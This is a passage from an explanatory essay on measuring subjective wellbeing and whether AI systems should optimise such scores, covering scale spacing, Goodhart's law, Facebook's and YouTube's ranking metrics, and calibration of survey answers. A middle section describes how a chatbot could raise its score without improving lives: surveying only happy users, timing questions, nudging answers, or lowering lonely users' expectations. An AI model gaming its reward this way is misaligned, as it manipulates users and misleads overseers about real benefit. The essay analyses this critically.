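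The calculation needs only Dana's ranking of possible lives, so unequal steps on a happiness scale don't affect it. It has its own weaknesses:

- Somebody has to choose the reference point. Full health seems natural, but there is no obvious reference amount of friendship or free time, and a different choice can reorder people.
- Dana may not know what she would give up. The Treasury's evidence that people predict their feelings badly applies to questions like these.
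- Economists, Fleurbaey among them, have estimated the trade-offs from life satisfaction surveys, which brings back the unstable ratios that Kaiser and Lepinteur found.
- People who have given up hope may also have lowered what they prefer, so Sen's worry doesn't entirely go away.

Fleurbaey uses "preferences" to mean considered preferences between whole ways of living, and nobody has a cheap way to collect those from millions of users. A company that trains a chatbot on raters' choices between two replies is not respecting preferences in this sense, because the raters are only judging replies, and they do it in a few seconds.

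### What would follow for an AI objective

Suppose groups X and Y are the users of two versions of a companion chatbot. The first version leaves everyone fairly happy. The second leaves 60% of its users very happy and 40% unhappy. A system that maximises the average score will choose the second version if an engineer scores unhappy, fairly happy and very happy as 0, 1 and 2, but the first if the scores are 0, 1 and 1.5. The survey data can't settle which scoring is right. Whoever sets the numbers therefore makes a moral decision about how much the unhappy users matter, perhaps without noticing.

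An analyst who monitors or evaluates a product can report the result under several spacings of the scale points and say that it is unclear. An algorithm that ranks millions of items has to use one set of numbers, and it constantly weighs small gains for some people against small losses for others, which is where spacing matters most. Kaiser and Lepinteur's evidence suggests that changing the spacing usually does not reverse the sign of a large, well-measured effect, but the effects of single replies or videos are tiny, and so are many of the differences between them.

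The relative sizes of the gaps between scale points would also matter when a government compares programmes. If the debt-advice chatbot and the group support programme help people at different points on the scale, a modest change in spacing could change which one costs less per WELLBY.

Bond and Lang prefer to measure outcomes directly where possible. In a report by Medical Xpress (2019), Lang recommended indicators such as suicide, longevity, morbidity and environmental degradation, and Bond called a single summary score "a really seductive thing". Reward signals for AI systems are normally single summary scores.

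Some uses of the answers don't depend on how the points on the scale are spaced. A company could make a rule that it will release an update only if the share of users at or above each point on the scale stays the same or rises. Many updates would raise the share at some points and lower it at others, and the rule gives no guidance on those. The company could also count the people below a fixed line, such as those who answer 4 or less on life satisfaction, which the ONS labels "low". Rescoring the answers can't change this count as long as it keeps them in order, because everyone stays on the same side of the line.

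The line has to be fixed in advance, because X does better on a count of the unhappiest people and Y does better on a count of the happiest. A count is also a crude reward, since a system rewarded for reducing it would gain nothing by moving someone from 0 to 3 and would do best by concentrating on people already at 4. The count still assumes that people mean the same thing by a 4. It includes Ana, who answers 4 when her underlying wellbeing is 4, but misses Ben, who keeps to the upper middle of the scale and answers 5 at the same level. It can also miss Sen's contented poor, who may answer 7.

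## The case for measuring wellbeing without optimising it

Some economists trust wellbeing scores much more than Bond and Lang do but still don't want anyone to maximise them. They think the scores are informative until someone is rewarded for raising them. The Swiss economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer have made this argument about governments for years, and most of it also applies to AI systems.

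### Frey and Stutzer on national happiness

Frey and Stutzer (2008), in *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?*, admit to being euphoric about happiness research. They consider reported life satisfaction the best available approximation to what economists mean by a person's welfare, and they signed a call for national wellbeing indicators. They suspect that uneven steps on the scale and differences between people cause less trouble in practice than in theory, and they worry instead about incentives.

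In their model, a government cares about making people happy, the private benefits of office and its party's ideology. It pursues its own mix of the three when it is sure of re-election. Otherwise it seeks votes, and raises happiness only where doing so also wins votes. If you replace votes with revenue, the model describes a company fairly well.

If voters judge the government by a happiness index, manipulating the index may be much easier than improving people's lives. *Political economy of happiness* (Frey and Gallus, 2013) lists ways to manipulate it. A government could run the survey in spring or on Valentine's Day, and ask about wellbeing before asking about politics. It could leave out prisoners and immigrants, send reminders only to contented people who haven't replied, and discard very low answers as not serious. If the results were still disappointing, it could introduce a different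 index and present it as an improvement.

Frey and Gallus take their examples of manipulation from other statistics. Governments have lowered the unemployment rate by no longer counting the long-term unemployed. Several European countries, most notably Greece and Italy, used accounting tricks to meet the deficit and debt limits for joining the euro. Argentina reported inflation of 9.7% when the real figure was probably close to 24%. Frey and Gallus admit that little research exists on how common such manipulation is, so their case against a happiness index is an argument from analogy. The analogy is reasonable because a false happiness figure is harder to expose than a false inflation figure, which anyone can check against shop prices.

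Frey and Stutzer also expect survey respondents to answer strategically. A left-wing voter under a right-wing government has a reason to report being less happy than they are. Stutzer (2019), in *Happiness and Public Policy*, gives the example of a scheme that sends money to regions with low wellbeing, where everybody in a region gains if its people exaggerate their misery. Respondents lose almost nothing by lying, and Stutzer knows of no way of asking the question that would make it in their interest to answer honestly. In a national survey, one person's lie hardly moves the average, so many people may not bother to lie. Users of a personalised app have more reason to, because one user's answer can change what that user gets.

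Their last objection, which would hold even if everyone answered honestly, is that maximising happiness reduces citizens to "metric stations" that report a number and have no further say. Stutzer cites an experiment that randomly assigned 49 Indonesian villages to choose a local development project either through representatives or by a vote of all the villagers. The two methods picked much the same projects, but villagers who had voted were far more satisfied with the choice. Users of an app that tunes itself to their survey answers are more like metric stations than voters, unless they also get to choose what the app aims for, as Anderson and colleagues propose.

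Frey and Stutzer would therefore publish several wellbeing indicators, broken down by region, and let political parties and citizens argue over them. Stutzer hopes people will keep answering truthfully if the survey is one of several inputs and no decision follows from it automatically.

### Goodhart's law

The general principle is Goodhart's law, which the British economist Charles Goodhart stated in 1975 about attempts to steer the economy through the quantity of money. As Frey and Stutzer (2010) put it in *Happiness and Public Choice*, a statistical relationship "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". A popular short version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

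The reporting function, R = a + bW, helps to explain why. Evidence that R rises and falls with W comes mostly from surveys where nobody was trying to change R. In those conditions, a and b vary for reasons that have little to do with the researcher, and W accounts for a useful share of the differences in R. Somebody rewarded for a higher R will use whichever method is easiest, which could be raising W, raising a, or changing whose R goes into the average. The more the score rises through methods other than raising W, the less we can infer about W from a high score.

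A wellbeing scale can become unreliable once it is a target, as Goodhart's law predicts. How quickly this happens depends on how hard people try to raise the score and how many ways they can do so without improving wellbeing. A government tries a handful of policies between elections, while a recommender can test thousands of variations in a month.

### How a score can rise when lives don't improve

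If 800 of an app's 1,000 users rate their life satisfaction 7 and the other 200 rate it 3, the average is 6.2. There are at least five ways to raise that average without improving anyone's life.

- **Choosing whom to survey.** If the survey goes only to frequent users, and this leaves out 100 of the unhappy ones, the average rises to 6.56. Nobody's answer has changed.
- **Losing unhappy users.** If those 100 people delete the app, the average also becomes 6.56.
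- **Asking at a good moment.** Frey and Gallus's government has to pick one date for the whole country. A chatbot can wait until each user has just had a pleasant exchange.
- **Nudging the answer.** A chatbot might remark that the user seems much happier than last month and then ask how satisfied they are. A user who has grown fond of it may not want to disappoint it.
- **Lowering expectations.** A companion chatbot might keep telling a lonely user that most people have no close friends. The user's answer may go from 5 to 6 because the standard has dropped.

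Lowering expectations is the hardest of these to judge. Some people would count the user's contentment as a real gain, and others, such as Sen, would not. Frey and Stutzer imagine a government that makes its people humble so that they appreciate small improvements, or one that hands out a pill that makes everybody happy. They point out that we can't use a rule of maximising happiness to decide whether either policy is acceptable, because anything that raises the score is acceptable under that rule.

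Someone who drops outliers or switches to a more favourable index does so knowingly. But the five routes above can all occur without anyone intending it, as long as the software controls the relevant factor, such as when the survey appears or how the chatbot talks, and keeps whatever scores best.

Suppose the app tests two new versions, each on a group of 1,000 people like those above. Version A helps 100 of them enough to raise their answers by one point, which brings its average to 6.3. Version B helps nobody, but its relentless cheerfulness annoys unhappy users and 100 of them leave, which brings its average to 6.56. A rule that selects the version with the higher average will select B, even though no engineer decided to drive unhappy people away and the software has no concept of an unhappy person.

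The company can fix this fault by counting everybody who received a version, including those who quit. Version A then scores higher, 6.3 to 6.2. But the company has to get answers from people who have already deleted its app, and the fix does nothing about timing, nudging or expectations.

Choosing the version with the highest score also favours lucky results. If answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of 1,000 people will typically be off by about 0.06 through chance. If developers test 1,000 versions with no effect on 1,000 people each, the best will seem to raise life satisfaction by about 0.2, four times the gain in the example of the public chatbot for debt and housing problems. Stutzer makes the same point about public policy, where the best-scoring of many interventions is quite likely to be a false positive.

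### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook changed how it ranked posts in the News Feed. In the *META Q4 2017 Earnings Call*, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told investors that the company wanted its services to be good for people's wellbeing. He said that research linked connecting with other people on social media to happiness and health, and that passively watching videos might not have the same effect.

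Several steps separated wellbeing from what Facebook's software maximised. Stray, writing for the Partnership on AI, reconstructed them from public statements. For years Facebook had asked a panel of thousands of people which content they had found most meaningful. It used the answers to train a model that predicted which posts would lead to meaningful interactions, and ranked those posts higher. *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021) describes a similar system from inside the company. The models there predict actions such as liking or commenting on a post, and surveys about what was meaningful or "worth their time" help to decide how much each predicted action counts. None of the survey questions asks about life as a whole.

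*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports, from internal documents, that the company measured success in points. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare earned five, and a significant comment earned 30, with multipliers that depended on how the people knew each other. Leaving the multipliers aside, a holiday photo with 200 likes and five significant comments earns 350 points, while a post that starts a fight, with 40 likes, 40 angry reactions and 40 significant comments, earns 1,440.

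In the summer of 2018, Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. Researchers reported that publishers and political parties were shifting towards outrage because it drew comments. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had taken its posts from half negative to 80% negative. The points were also easy to game. According to Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, a comment consisting of a single full stop counted as much as 15 likes until 2020.

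The change did some good. According to one internal memo, users found posts from people close to them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, though the 5% fall he announced to investors came from earlier changes to video recommendations. The company also had a commercial motive, because comments and reshares had been declining. The new ranking slowed the fall in comments.

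By 2020 managers were protecting the points themselves. Hagey and Horwitz quote a memo about a proposal to stop boosting posts that were likely to spread through long chains of reshares. According to the memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the change but not to launching it if it reduced meaningful social interactions too much. The points had begun as a stand-in for wellbeing, but they were now a reason to reject a change meant to limit false and divisive posts.

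Merrill and Oremus report that Facebook counted an angry reaction as five likes in 2017, then cut that weight in stages, reaching zero in September 2020. They found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were as active as before. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticises the newspaper's focus on anger, since all five new reactions had received the extra weight. That correction is fair, and the equal weighting fits Goodhart's law better than it fits a deliberate attempt to promote anger.

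This evidence comes from leaked documents that journalists selected, and a party's estimate of its own negativity is not a controlled experiment. A Facebook spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media. Facebook also never published what the change did to its users' wellbeing, so the case can't settle whether a life satisfaction score would fail as an objective. It supports only the narrower claim that comments were a decent sign of a meaningful exchange while publishers had little to gain from provoking them, and a worse one when a comment was worth 30 likes. The warning came from a survey whose scores nobody was rewarded for raising.

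### YouTube's satisfaction surveys

From 2012 to 2016, YouTube tried to reach a billion hours of watch time a day. Around 2015 it also began adding measures of user satisfaction to its recommendation system, and it sometimes asks users how satisfied they are with its recommendations. According to Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a 2020 workshop, predicted answers to such questions can be one term in a ranking formula, alongside predicted clicks and likes, rather than deciding the ranking alone as they do in the video app example.

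This is closer to optimising a survey score than anything Facebook did with its points, but the question is about videos rather than lives. YouTube hasn't disclosed the exact measures or what they achieved. When it made the related decision to penalise clickbait, watch time dropped and then recovered within a few months, which the investor John Doerr put down to people looking for more satisfying videos. This is slight evidence that a better objective can harm a company less than it fears, though watch time can't show whether viewers were better off.

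Few people answer surveys, so the workshop's organisers suggest paying users to answer a question every day. A system could then learn what makes a person answer more positively. Frey and Stutzer would object to this. Only some of what makes a person answer more positively also makes their life better, and learning from the answers doesn't limit a system to those things.

### Several measures, or a better target

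The OECD treats subjective wellbeing data as a complement to objective measures. Its Better Life Index includes both crime rates and the share of people who feel safe walking alone at night. Suppose a neighbourhood app is rewarded for making people feel safe and learns to hide reports of burglaries. More people will feel safe, but the burglary rate will stay the same, and anyone who looks at both figures can see the mismatch. This check works only while the app cannot control both figures.

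Defenders of wellbeing as an objective can accept nearly all of this and reply that every objective can be gamed. Clickbait exists because websites got paid for clicks, and the full-stop comments at Facebook were attempts to game an engagement score. Frey and Stutzer say that their argument does not support maximising national income instead. Stray's point that companies already optimise for something still stands, so the fair comparison is between a wellbeing score and engagement when both are being optimised.

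Engagement does badly in that comparison. Docherty and Biega (2022) argue in *(Re)Politicizing Digital Well-Being* that it isn't a sound universal proxy for wellbeing, even when nobody is gaming it, because much of people's wellbeing depends on their circumstances rather than on how they use a platform. In a trial of companion chatbots, appeal and wellbeing also diverged. However, Docherty and Biega's argument also counts against using a life satisfaction score as a reward, since rent, illness and discrimination would affect it far more than an app does.

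A company that optimises engagement can still use a wellbeing survey to detect the damage when people game the metric, as Facebook did in 2018. If it optimises the survey instead, it needs another way to find out that the target has gone wrong. It could keep a different wellbeing question out of the target, which would work as long as the two questions don't share the same weaknesses. A chatbot that has learned to lower people's expectations would probably raise scores on both.

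Measuring wellbeing without optimising it has a weakness: people can ignore a number that carries no reward. Frey and Stutzer rely on elections and rival parties to make politicians pay attention to the figures, but a company's users have no equivalent vote. Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation. Proposals to cut the weight given to angry reactions circulated that same year, but it stayed above zero until September 2020.

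## Whether the same answer means the same thing for different people

A company that monitors wellbeing without rewarding anyone for raising it still compares people whenever it compares one group's average with another's. The comparison can go wrong if users understand the question differently, for example if one thinks about their children and another about their salary. It can also go wrong if they understand the question the same way but use the numbers differently, as Ana and Ben did.

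### What people have in mind when they answer

For *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues (2021) asked about 3,000 American adults what they think about when they rate their lives. Each person answered one question about happiness, life satisfaction, the ladder or one of five new topics, then said how much weight they had given to different parts of life, to the past, present and future, and to themselves, their family and people further away.

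When answering the three established questions, people thought mostly about the present but gave some weight to the past and future. They put themselves first, then their immediate family, then everyone else. People who answered the ladder question focused more on themselves than people who answered the other two.

When economists use wellbeing scores to put a price on unemployment, for example, the result depends on the period people have in mind when they answer. If people answer only about the present, the figure is a one-time cost, but if they answer about their whole lives, it is an annual cost and the total is many times higher. Real answers fall somewhere between the two.

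When answering, women and unemployed people thought more about the present and their immediate family, while men and people with jobs thought more about their lives as a whole and wider circles of people. When Benjamin and colleagues adjusted for whom people had in mind, some of the wellbeing gaps between groups changed size.

People may not know how they arrived at an answer, so these explanations may be inaccurate. But the weights they gave to health, income and so on correlated with the trade-offs that people make in hypothetical choices about as well as weights from earlier research that didn't rely on introspection did.

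Small changes in wording moved the weights in predictable directions. Asking about "family" instead of "personal" wellbeing made people think far more about their families. One of the new questions, "how would you rate your overall personal well-being?", came closest to measuring how the respondent's own life is going now. A chatbot company probably wants to know this, but because the question is new, the company would have no national figures to compare its users with.

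### What the ladder brings to mind

The Cantril ladder is supposed to let people define the best possible life for themselves. *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth* (Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the picture of a ladder influences that definition. The researchers gave each of 1,581 British adults one of five versions of the question and asked them to describe in a few words what the top and bottom of the scale meant to them.

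With the original wording, 17.3% of the words people used to describe the top of the scale came from standard word lists about power and money. The share fell to about 11% without the ladder, to about 7% when the researchers also removed the words "top" and "bottom", and to about 5% when the scale ran up to "the most harmonious life for you". People still mentioned money without the ladder, but they wrote more about financial security than about being rich. They also wrote more about health, family and relationships than people did with the ladder.

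The effect is real but modest, since most of the words people used for the top of the ladder had nothing to do with power or money. A statistical model predicting from the descriptions whether someone had seen the ladder did only a little better than chance. Answers to the original question were also more closely related to where people placed themselves in society than answers to the version without a ladder were (0.54 against 0.43 on a standardised scale), but a gap of that size could be due to chance. The harmony version ran a month after the original with different people, so comparing those two is less reliable than comparing the original with the version without a ladder, which ran at the same time.

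Nilsson and colleagues also asked people which step they would like to be on. Fewer than a third chose 10 on the original ladder. The average was 8.4, compared with 8.9 without the ladder picture. It isn't clear why, but a system rewarded for moving everyone towards 10 would be aiming higher than most of these people said they wanted.

If the ladder leads people to think about money and status, it may overstate the benefit of a chatbot that helps people negotiate a pay rise relative to one that helps them reconcile with an estranged brother. The ordinary life satisfaction question doesn't mention a ladder, but Nilsson and colleagues didn't test it. They note that answers to the two questions correlate at about 0.75, and that in earlier research people mentioned wealth more when describing life satisfaction than when describing harmony.

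### Two groups at the same level

Now suppose everyone understands the question in the same way. Groups A and B both have a true wellbeing of 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. People in A report their wellbeing as it is. People in B avoid the low end of the scale, and their answers follow this rule:

reported score = 10 + 0.9 × true wellbeing

Suppose groups A and B both have a true wellbeing level of 60. A reports 60, but B reports 10 plus 0.9 times its true level, which is 64. A system that directs help to the group with the lower score will choose A, though the two groups are equally well off. It would still choose A if B's true level were 56, because B would then report 60.4.

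Rewarding the system for gains instead of levels would put B at the same disadvantage as Ben. If both groups' true wellbeing rises by 10 points, A's score rises by 10 and B's by 9.

The size of the error depends on people's true wellbeing. B overstates its wellbeing by 6 points at a true level of 40, by 4 at 60 and by 0 at 100. A correction estimated from people with low wellbeing would therefore be too large for people with higher wellbeing.

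There is some reason to hope that differences in how people use the scale are small in practice. Someone who picks a number wants other people to understand it, so they have a motive to use the scale as they expect others to. It is still fair to ask how anyone would know. *A Happy Probability* (2024), an Oxford working paper, examines a closely related question, whether one person's 7 out of 10 is the same as another's.

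### Calibration questions

One way to find out whether people use a scale alike is to ask them to rate something that is the same for everybody. Show A and B three grey circles and ask how dark each one is, from 0 to 100. Suppose A's average ratings are 30, 50 and 70, and B's are 37, 55 and 73. The circles are identical, so any difference between the ratings comes from how the groups use the scale. B's stretch and shift are:

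stretch = (73 − 37) ÷ (70 − 30) = 0.9

shift = 37 − 0.9 × 30 = 10

We can then convert B's wellbeing score to A's scale: (64 − 10) ÷ 0.9 = 60, so the gap disappears. This works only if people use the scale for their own lives much as they do for circles.

Daniel Benjamin also led the main attempt to do this with real data, *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023). The team recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Of the 5,970 people who finished the survey, they kept the 3,358 whose answers passed their quality checks.

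Each person answered 33 questions about their wellbeing on a slider from 0 to 100. Four were adapted from the ONS4. All four asked about the past year, and the anxiety question asked people to rate "not feeling anxious", so that a high score meant better wellbeing. Everyone also answered 18 calibration questions. Nine were visual, about the darkness of circles, the curviness of lines and the size of a region on a made-up continent. The other nine were vignettes, which are short descriptions of a situation for people to rate, such as how good somebody's memory is.

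The analysis took three steps:

1. The researchers averaged all the respondents' ratings of each calibration question. These 18 averages served as the common scale, since no true answer exists for how dark a circle is out of 100.
2. They fitted a straight line for each person, with the 18 averages on one axis and that person's ratings on the other. The slope is the person's stretch. Their shift is how far the line lies above or below the common scale at about 60, where differences in shift and stretch are easiest to separate. Group B in the example would have a shift of 4 and a stretch of 0.9.
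3. They used the estimates to correct statistics for the whole sample, such as averages and differences between groups.

They didn't correct each person's own score because 18 questions are too few to estimate one person's stretch precisely. The typical error in an estimate was 0.27, while the estimates themselves had a standard deviation of only 0.38. Correcting an individual's score also means dividing by their stretch, so an estimate close to zero gives an absurd result. A company could therefore use the method to compare groups of users, but a chatbot that adapts to each user couldn't use it to find out how that user is really doing.

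People's use of the scale varied a lot. The standard deviation of the shift was about 8 points out of 100, and 95% of people had a stretch between 0.4 and 1.6. If two people's lives both improve by 20 points on the common scale, someone with a stretch of 0.4 will report a gain of 8 and someone with a stretch of 1.6 a gain of 32. However, age, income, marriage and the other recorded characteristics explained only 7% of the variation in shift and 14% of the variation in stretch. Most of the differences are between individuals within the same group, and differences in shift tend to average out in large groups.

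As a check, the researchers asked people to rate their height from 0 to 100 and also to give it in feet and inches. If the two agreed perfectly, the standardised coefficient linking them would be 1. The adjustment raised it from 0.49 to 0.85 for height and from 0.40 to 0.91 for weight.

### What the adjustment changed

The adjustment made little difference to which groups were more satisfied with their lives, but it mattered more for anxiety. These are the differences in score, in points out of 100, between people who are otherwise similar:

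| Characteristic | Life satisfaction, raw | Life satisfaction, adjusted | Freedom from anxiety, raw | Freedom from anxiety, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed | −8.3 | −9.2 | −7.7 | −7.0 |
| Married | 9.7 | 8.9 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| College degree | 2.1 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| One step more religious attendance (0 to 5) | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| One unit of log income | 5.1 | 5.1 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

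About half of the link between religious attendance and freedom from anxiety came from differences in how people used the scale. Religious people also tended to give higher ratings to circles and vignettes.

Differences in scale use mattered less for life satisfaction than for anxiety because average life satisfaction was near 70, where most groups use the scale alike, while average freedom from anxiety was near 55, where they diverge more. The example of A and B shows the same pattern, with their scores getting closer as true wellbeing rises. A company therefore can't assume that a question that works for comparing fairly contented Americans will work for other groups. In a group whose average life satisfaction is 50, differences in scale use might matter as much as they did for anxiety.

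Even the small corrections to life satisfaction are large compared with the effects software may have. Correcting for scale use narrowed the gap between married and unmarried people by 0.8 points out of 100, or 0.08 on a 0 to 10 scale, while the imaginary debt-advice chatbot raised life satisfaction by 0.05. A system that chooses which group to help based on differences that small could easily be responding to differences in how people use the scale.

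Estimates of inequality in wellbeing, commonly measured by the variance of people's answers, changed much more. The adjustment cut the variance for life satisfaction from 662 to 274, and more than halved it for all four ONS-based questions. About four-fifths of the fall came from removing random noise in the answers and one-fifth from removing differences in scale use. The finding that happiness varies more within countries than between them therefore partly reflects noise, because averaging each country's answers removes much of it from the differences between countries.

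Noise also makes a product's effects look smaller, because researchers often report an effect as a fraction of the standard deviation, which noise inflates. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the raw standard deviation is about 1.5 times too large, so an app that appears to raise wellbeing by 0.10 SD may be raising it by about 0.15 SD.

### Randomised trials and repeated surveys

Randomised trials avoid part of the problem, because people with unusual shifts are equally likely to end up in either group. But they don't deal with stretch. Suppose half of a chatbot's users have a stretch of 1.4 and the other half 0.6. One version of the chatbot raises the first half's wellbeing by 2 points and the second half's by 6, so their answers rise by 2.8 and 3.6, an average of 3.2. Another version does the reverse, so their answers rise by 8.4 and 1.2, an average of 4.8. Both versions raise wellbeing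 by an average of 4 points, but the second appears to do 50% more good, because its larger gains go to the people who use more of the scale.

Comparing each user with themselves removes the shift only if it stays the same between surveys. Benjamin and colleagues tested this by asking 2,472 of their respondents the same 18 calibration questions again, typically seven weeks later. About 89% of the variance in stretch was stable, compared with only 55% of the variance in shift.

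People seem to have a lasting habit of using a wide or narrow range of the scale, but how high they place their answers depends partly on the day. Between two surveys, the same person's answers would typically move up or down by an estimated 7 points out of 100 for this reason alone. These changes largely average out across thousands of users. But if a single user's score rises from 62 to 68, a change in how they used the scale that day is as good an explanation as an improvement in their life.

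### Vignettes

Since the early 2000s, researchers have used vignettes to correct for differences in how people use rating scales. Respondents rate the life of a fictional person as well as their own. If A rates the fictional person's life 60 and B rates it 64, the researcher concludes that B uses higher numbers and lowers B's ratings of their own life to match.

Adjusting scores with vignettes assumes that everyone pictures the same life and rates other people's lives by the standards they use for their own. But a vignette can't describe a whole life, so people fill in the gaps. Suppose one describes Sam, who is 45 and divorced with a steady job, but doesn't mention friends. A lonely respondent may picture a lonely Sam and give him 40, while a sociable one pictures Sam with friends and gives him 60. The researcher mistakes this for a difference in scale use and raises the lonely respondent's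 own score by about 20 points, which removes a real difference in wellbeing. The economist Angus Deaton has also objected that people may be unable to imagine a situation very different from their own.

In Benjamin and colleagues' data, people who rated the vignettes higher also rated their own lives higher, with a correlation of 0.39. The correlation was only 0.12 for the visual questions. Vignettes may better capture how people rate wellbeing, or people may be projecting their own lives onto them. The correlations barely changed when the instructions asked about other people's lives instead of "your" life, so people may fill in missing details with their own circumstances either way.

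When calibration questions ask people to rate the shade of a grey circle, everyone sees the same circle, but their ratings may reveal little about how they rate their marriages. In a follow-up survey with 388 calibration questions, roughly three-fifths of the variation in scale use, on average, was common to all the topics. Circles can't correct for differences in scale use that are specific to wellbeing.

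According to the Happier Lives Institute, most earlier studies that tried to correct for differences in how people use scales found that answers weren't perfectly comparable, but that the errors were usually too small to turn a positive effect into a negative one. The institute also warned that nobody had properly checked whether the different correction methods agree. Its pilot survey of 128 people in Britain tried out several of these methods but was too small to show how comparable the answers were.

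### What the evaluators criticised

The Unjournal, which publishes expert evaluations of research, asked Caspar Kaiser and Alberto Prati to assess the calibration study. According to its *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025), both gave the study 95 out of 100 overall, and their criticisms were mostly about whether the calibration would work elsewhere.

Prati's main concern was the number of extra questions. Space in a national survey is scarce, and even two can be a burden. The study used 18, and it isn't clear how well the correction works with two or three. He suspects that this burden is an important reason why vignettes haven't become standard in twenty years. An app has more room for questions than a national survey, but users may be puzzled if a chatbot asks them to rate circles.

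Kaiser, who also worked on the study of unequal steps between scale points, wanted a direct comparison with the standard statistical model for vignettes. He also wanted results from other countries and from conventional survey panels, since Mechanical Turk workers are younger and better educated than Americans in general. He doubted that any single calibration question could both look the same to everybody and draw on the standards people apply to their own lives.

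He thought the most important finding was how little the correction changed the results for life satisfaction, and called it good news for the field if it holds up. That seems right for comparisons between large groups in the United States. The finding is weaker support for comparing users in Finland with users in India, because everyone in the study lived in the United States.

### Countries and languages

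National averages on the ladder differ greatly between the top and bottom of the world rankings but very little among the top countries (Replication Index, 2026). Differences in how people use the scale therefore cast more doubt on claims that Finns are happier than Danes than on claims that either group is happier than people in the poorest countries.

*Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) compares the ladder with the life satisfaction question in three large international surveys. The two questions produced different distributions of answers and different rankings of countries. The pattern of differences varied between surveys, with no simple explanation. Some of this may come from how each country's survey is carried out, for instance by telephone or on the web. A company that uses the ladder in one country and the life satisfaction question in another can't treat the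 results as the same measure.

School grading may also affect how people use wellbeing scales. A study that Benjamin and colleagues cite found that countries' average wellbeing scores are related to the passing mark in their schools. If 5 out of 10 is a pass in one country and 7 in another, people may apply those meanings when they rate their lives.

The distribution of answers also differs between countries. *The econometrics of happiness* (2018) reports that in rich countries the most common answer to a life satisfaction question can be as high as 8 and the standard deviation as small as 1.5 points, while answers worldwide centre near the middle of the scale. A gain of 0.1 points is 0.07 standard deviations in a country where the standard deviation is 1.5, and 0.04 where it is 2.5. A company that converts its results to standard deviations would therefore see a larger effect in the first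 country even if its product had helped everybody equally.

Nilsson and colleagues suspect that the ladder's associations with status may matter even more outside the West, where many cultures place more value on harmony and modesty, but they tested only people in Britain. *Globally inclusive measures of subjective well-being*, an OECD working paper by Smith, Frieling and colleagues (2025), found gaps in the research both between and within countries. It also found that current measures tend to miss calm, pleasant feelings and the quality of people's relationships. Questions that would fill those gaps exist, but evidence of their validity is still limited.

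WHO-5 has some advantages over the ladder here. It covers calm, and it asks how often people felt something, which they can at least try to count. Its five statements also allow a check that a single question doesn't. If one version translates "calm" with a word closer to "sleepy", people in that country will score oddly low on that statement compared with the other four, and a researcher can spot the problem. But if people there avoid the answer "all of the time" on principle, all five scores will be lower, and a researcher comparing the statements can't tell this from lower wellbeing.

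### The data that would settle the matter

Benjamin and colleagues want a nationally representative survey to include calibration questions, so that other researchers can use the results to correct older surveys that never asked them. A revised version of their study will add data from the Understanding America Study, a large representative panel, and they plan to examine how few calibration questions are enough. That would answer Prati's objection and part of Kaiser's.

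Data from one rich country can't show whether the method works in others, and The Unjournal lists poorer countries among the open questions. A useful survey there would ask the ladder, life satisfaction and WHO-5 questions in several languages, along with circles, vignettes and ratings of measurable things such as height. We could have some confidence in the corrections if all three agreed. Otherwise, at least one would be picking up something other than scale use. Asking people to describe the top of the scale in a few words, as Nilsson and colleagues did, would show whether they were answering the same question.

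For AI systems, the most useful data would come from trials in which both the users and the comparison group answer calibration questions, such as how dark a circle is, at the start and the end. The circles would be equally dark both times, so if the users' ratings of them changed and the comparison group's didn't, the chatbot would have changed how people use the scale. Part of any difference between the groups' wellbeing scores would then come from that change. Detecting a change in shift equivalent to 0.05 points on a 0 to 10 scale, the size of the debt-advice chatbot's effect, would take roughly 5,000 people in each group, even if everyone answered all 18 questions.

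## Whether people adapt to changes or reinterpret the scale

Calibration questions could show that a chatbot's users have started rating everything higher, including grey circles. They would miss a change only in people's idea of a good life. This makes it hard to interpret an answer like Ana's, which the app raised to 8 but which was back at 6 a year later. The benefit may have faded (adaptation), or her standards may have risen (rescaling). For decades, most psychologists assumed that the cause was adaptation.

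### The set point

In 1971 the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell argued that people judge each experience against what they are used to. They took the idea from research on perception, where somebody who has been lifting heavy boxes finds a medium one light. Good experiences raise the standard, so the pleasure in each one fades, and people need a constant supply of new ones to stay content. Brickman and Campbell called this the hedonic treadmill. Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, note that under this theory the happiest adult would be someone who had a moderately unhappy childhood, and no policy could raise a population's wellbeing for long.

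Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman made the idea famous in 1978. They studied 22 winners of large lottery prizes, 29 people paralysed in accidents, and a comparison group of 22. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average, the comparison group at 3.82 and the accident victims at 2.96. The winners' lead was not statistically significant, but the accident victims were clearly less happy than the comparison group. Many writers have since cited the study as proof that people's happiness recovers completely after paralysis. *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Prati and Senik, 2026) points out that this misquotes the study, because Brickman and his co-authors wrote that the accident victims' results gave the theory less support.

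David Lykken and Auke Tellegen proposed the strongest version of adaptation theory in 1996. According to *Reactions to macro-level shocks and re-examination of adaptation theory using Big Data*, they concluded that adaptation is quick, complete and inevitable, and that genes and personality explain nearly all of the lasting differences in happiness between people. On this view, everyone has a set point, a level of happiness they return to whatever happens to them.

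### What happens after major events

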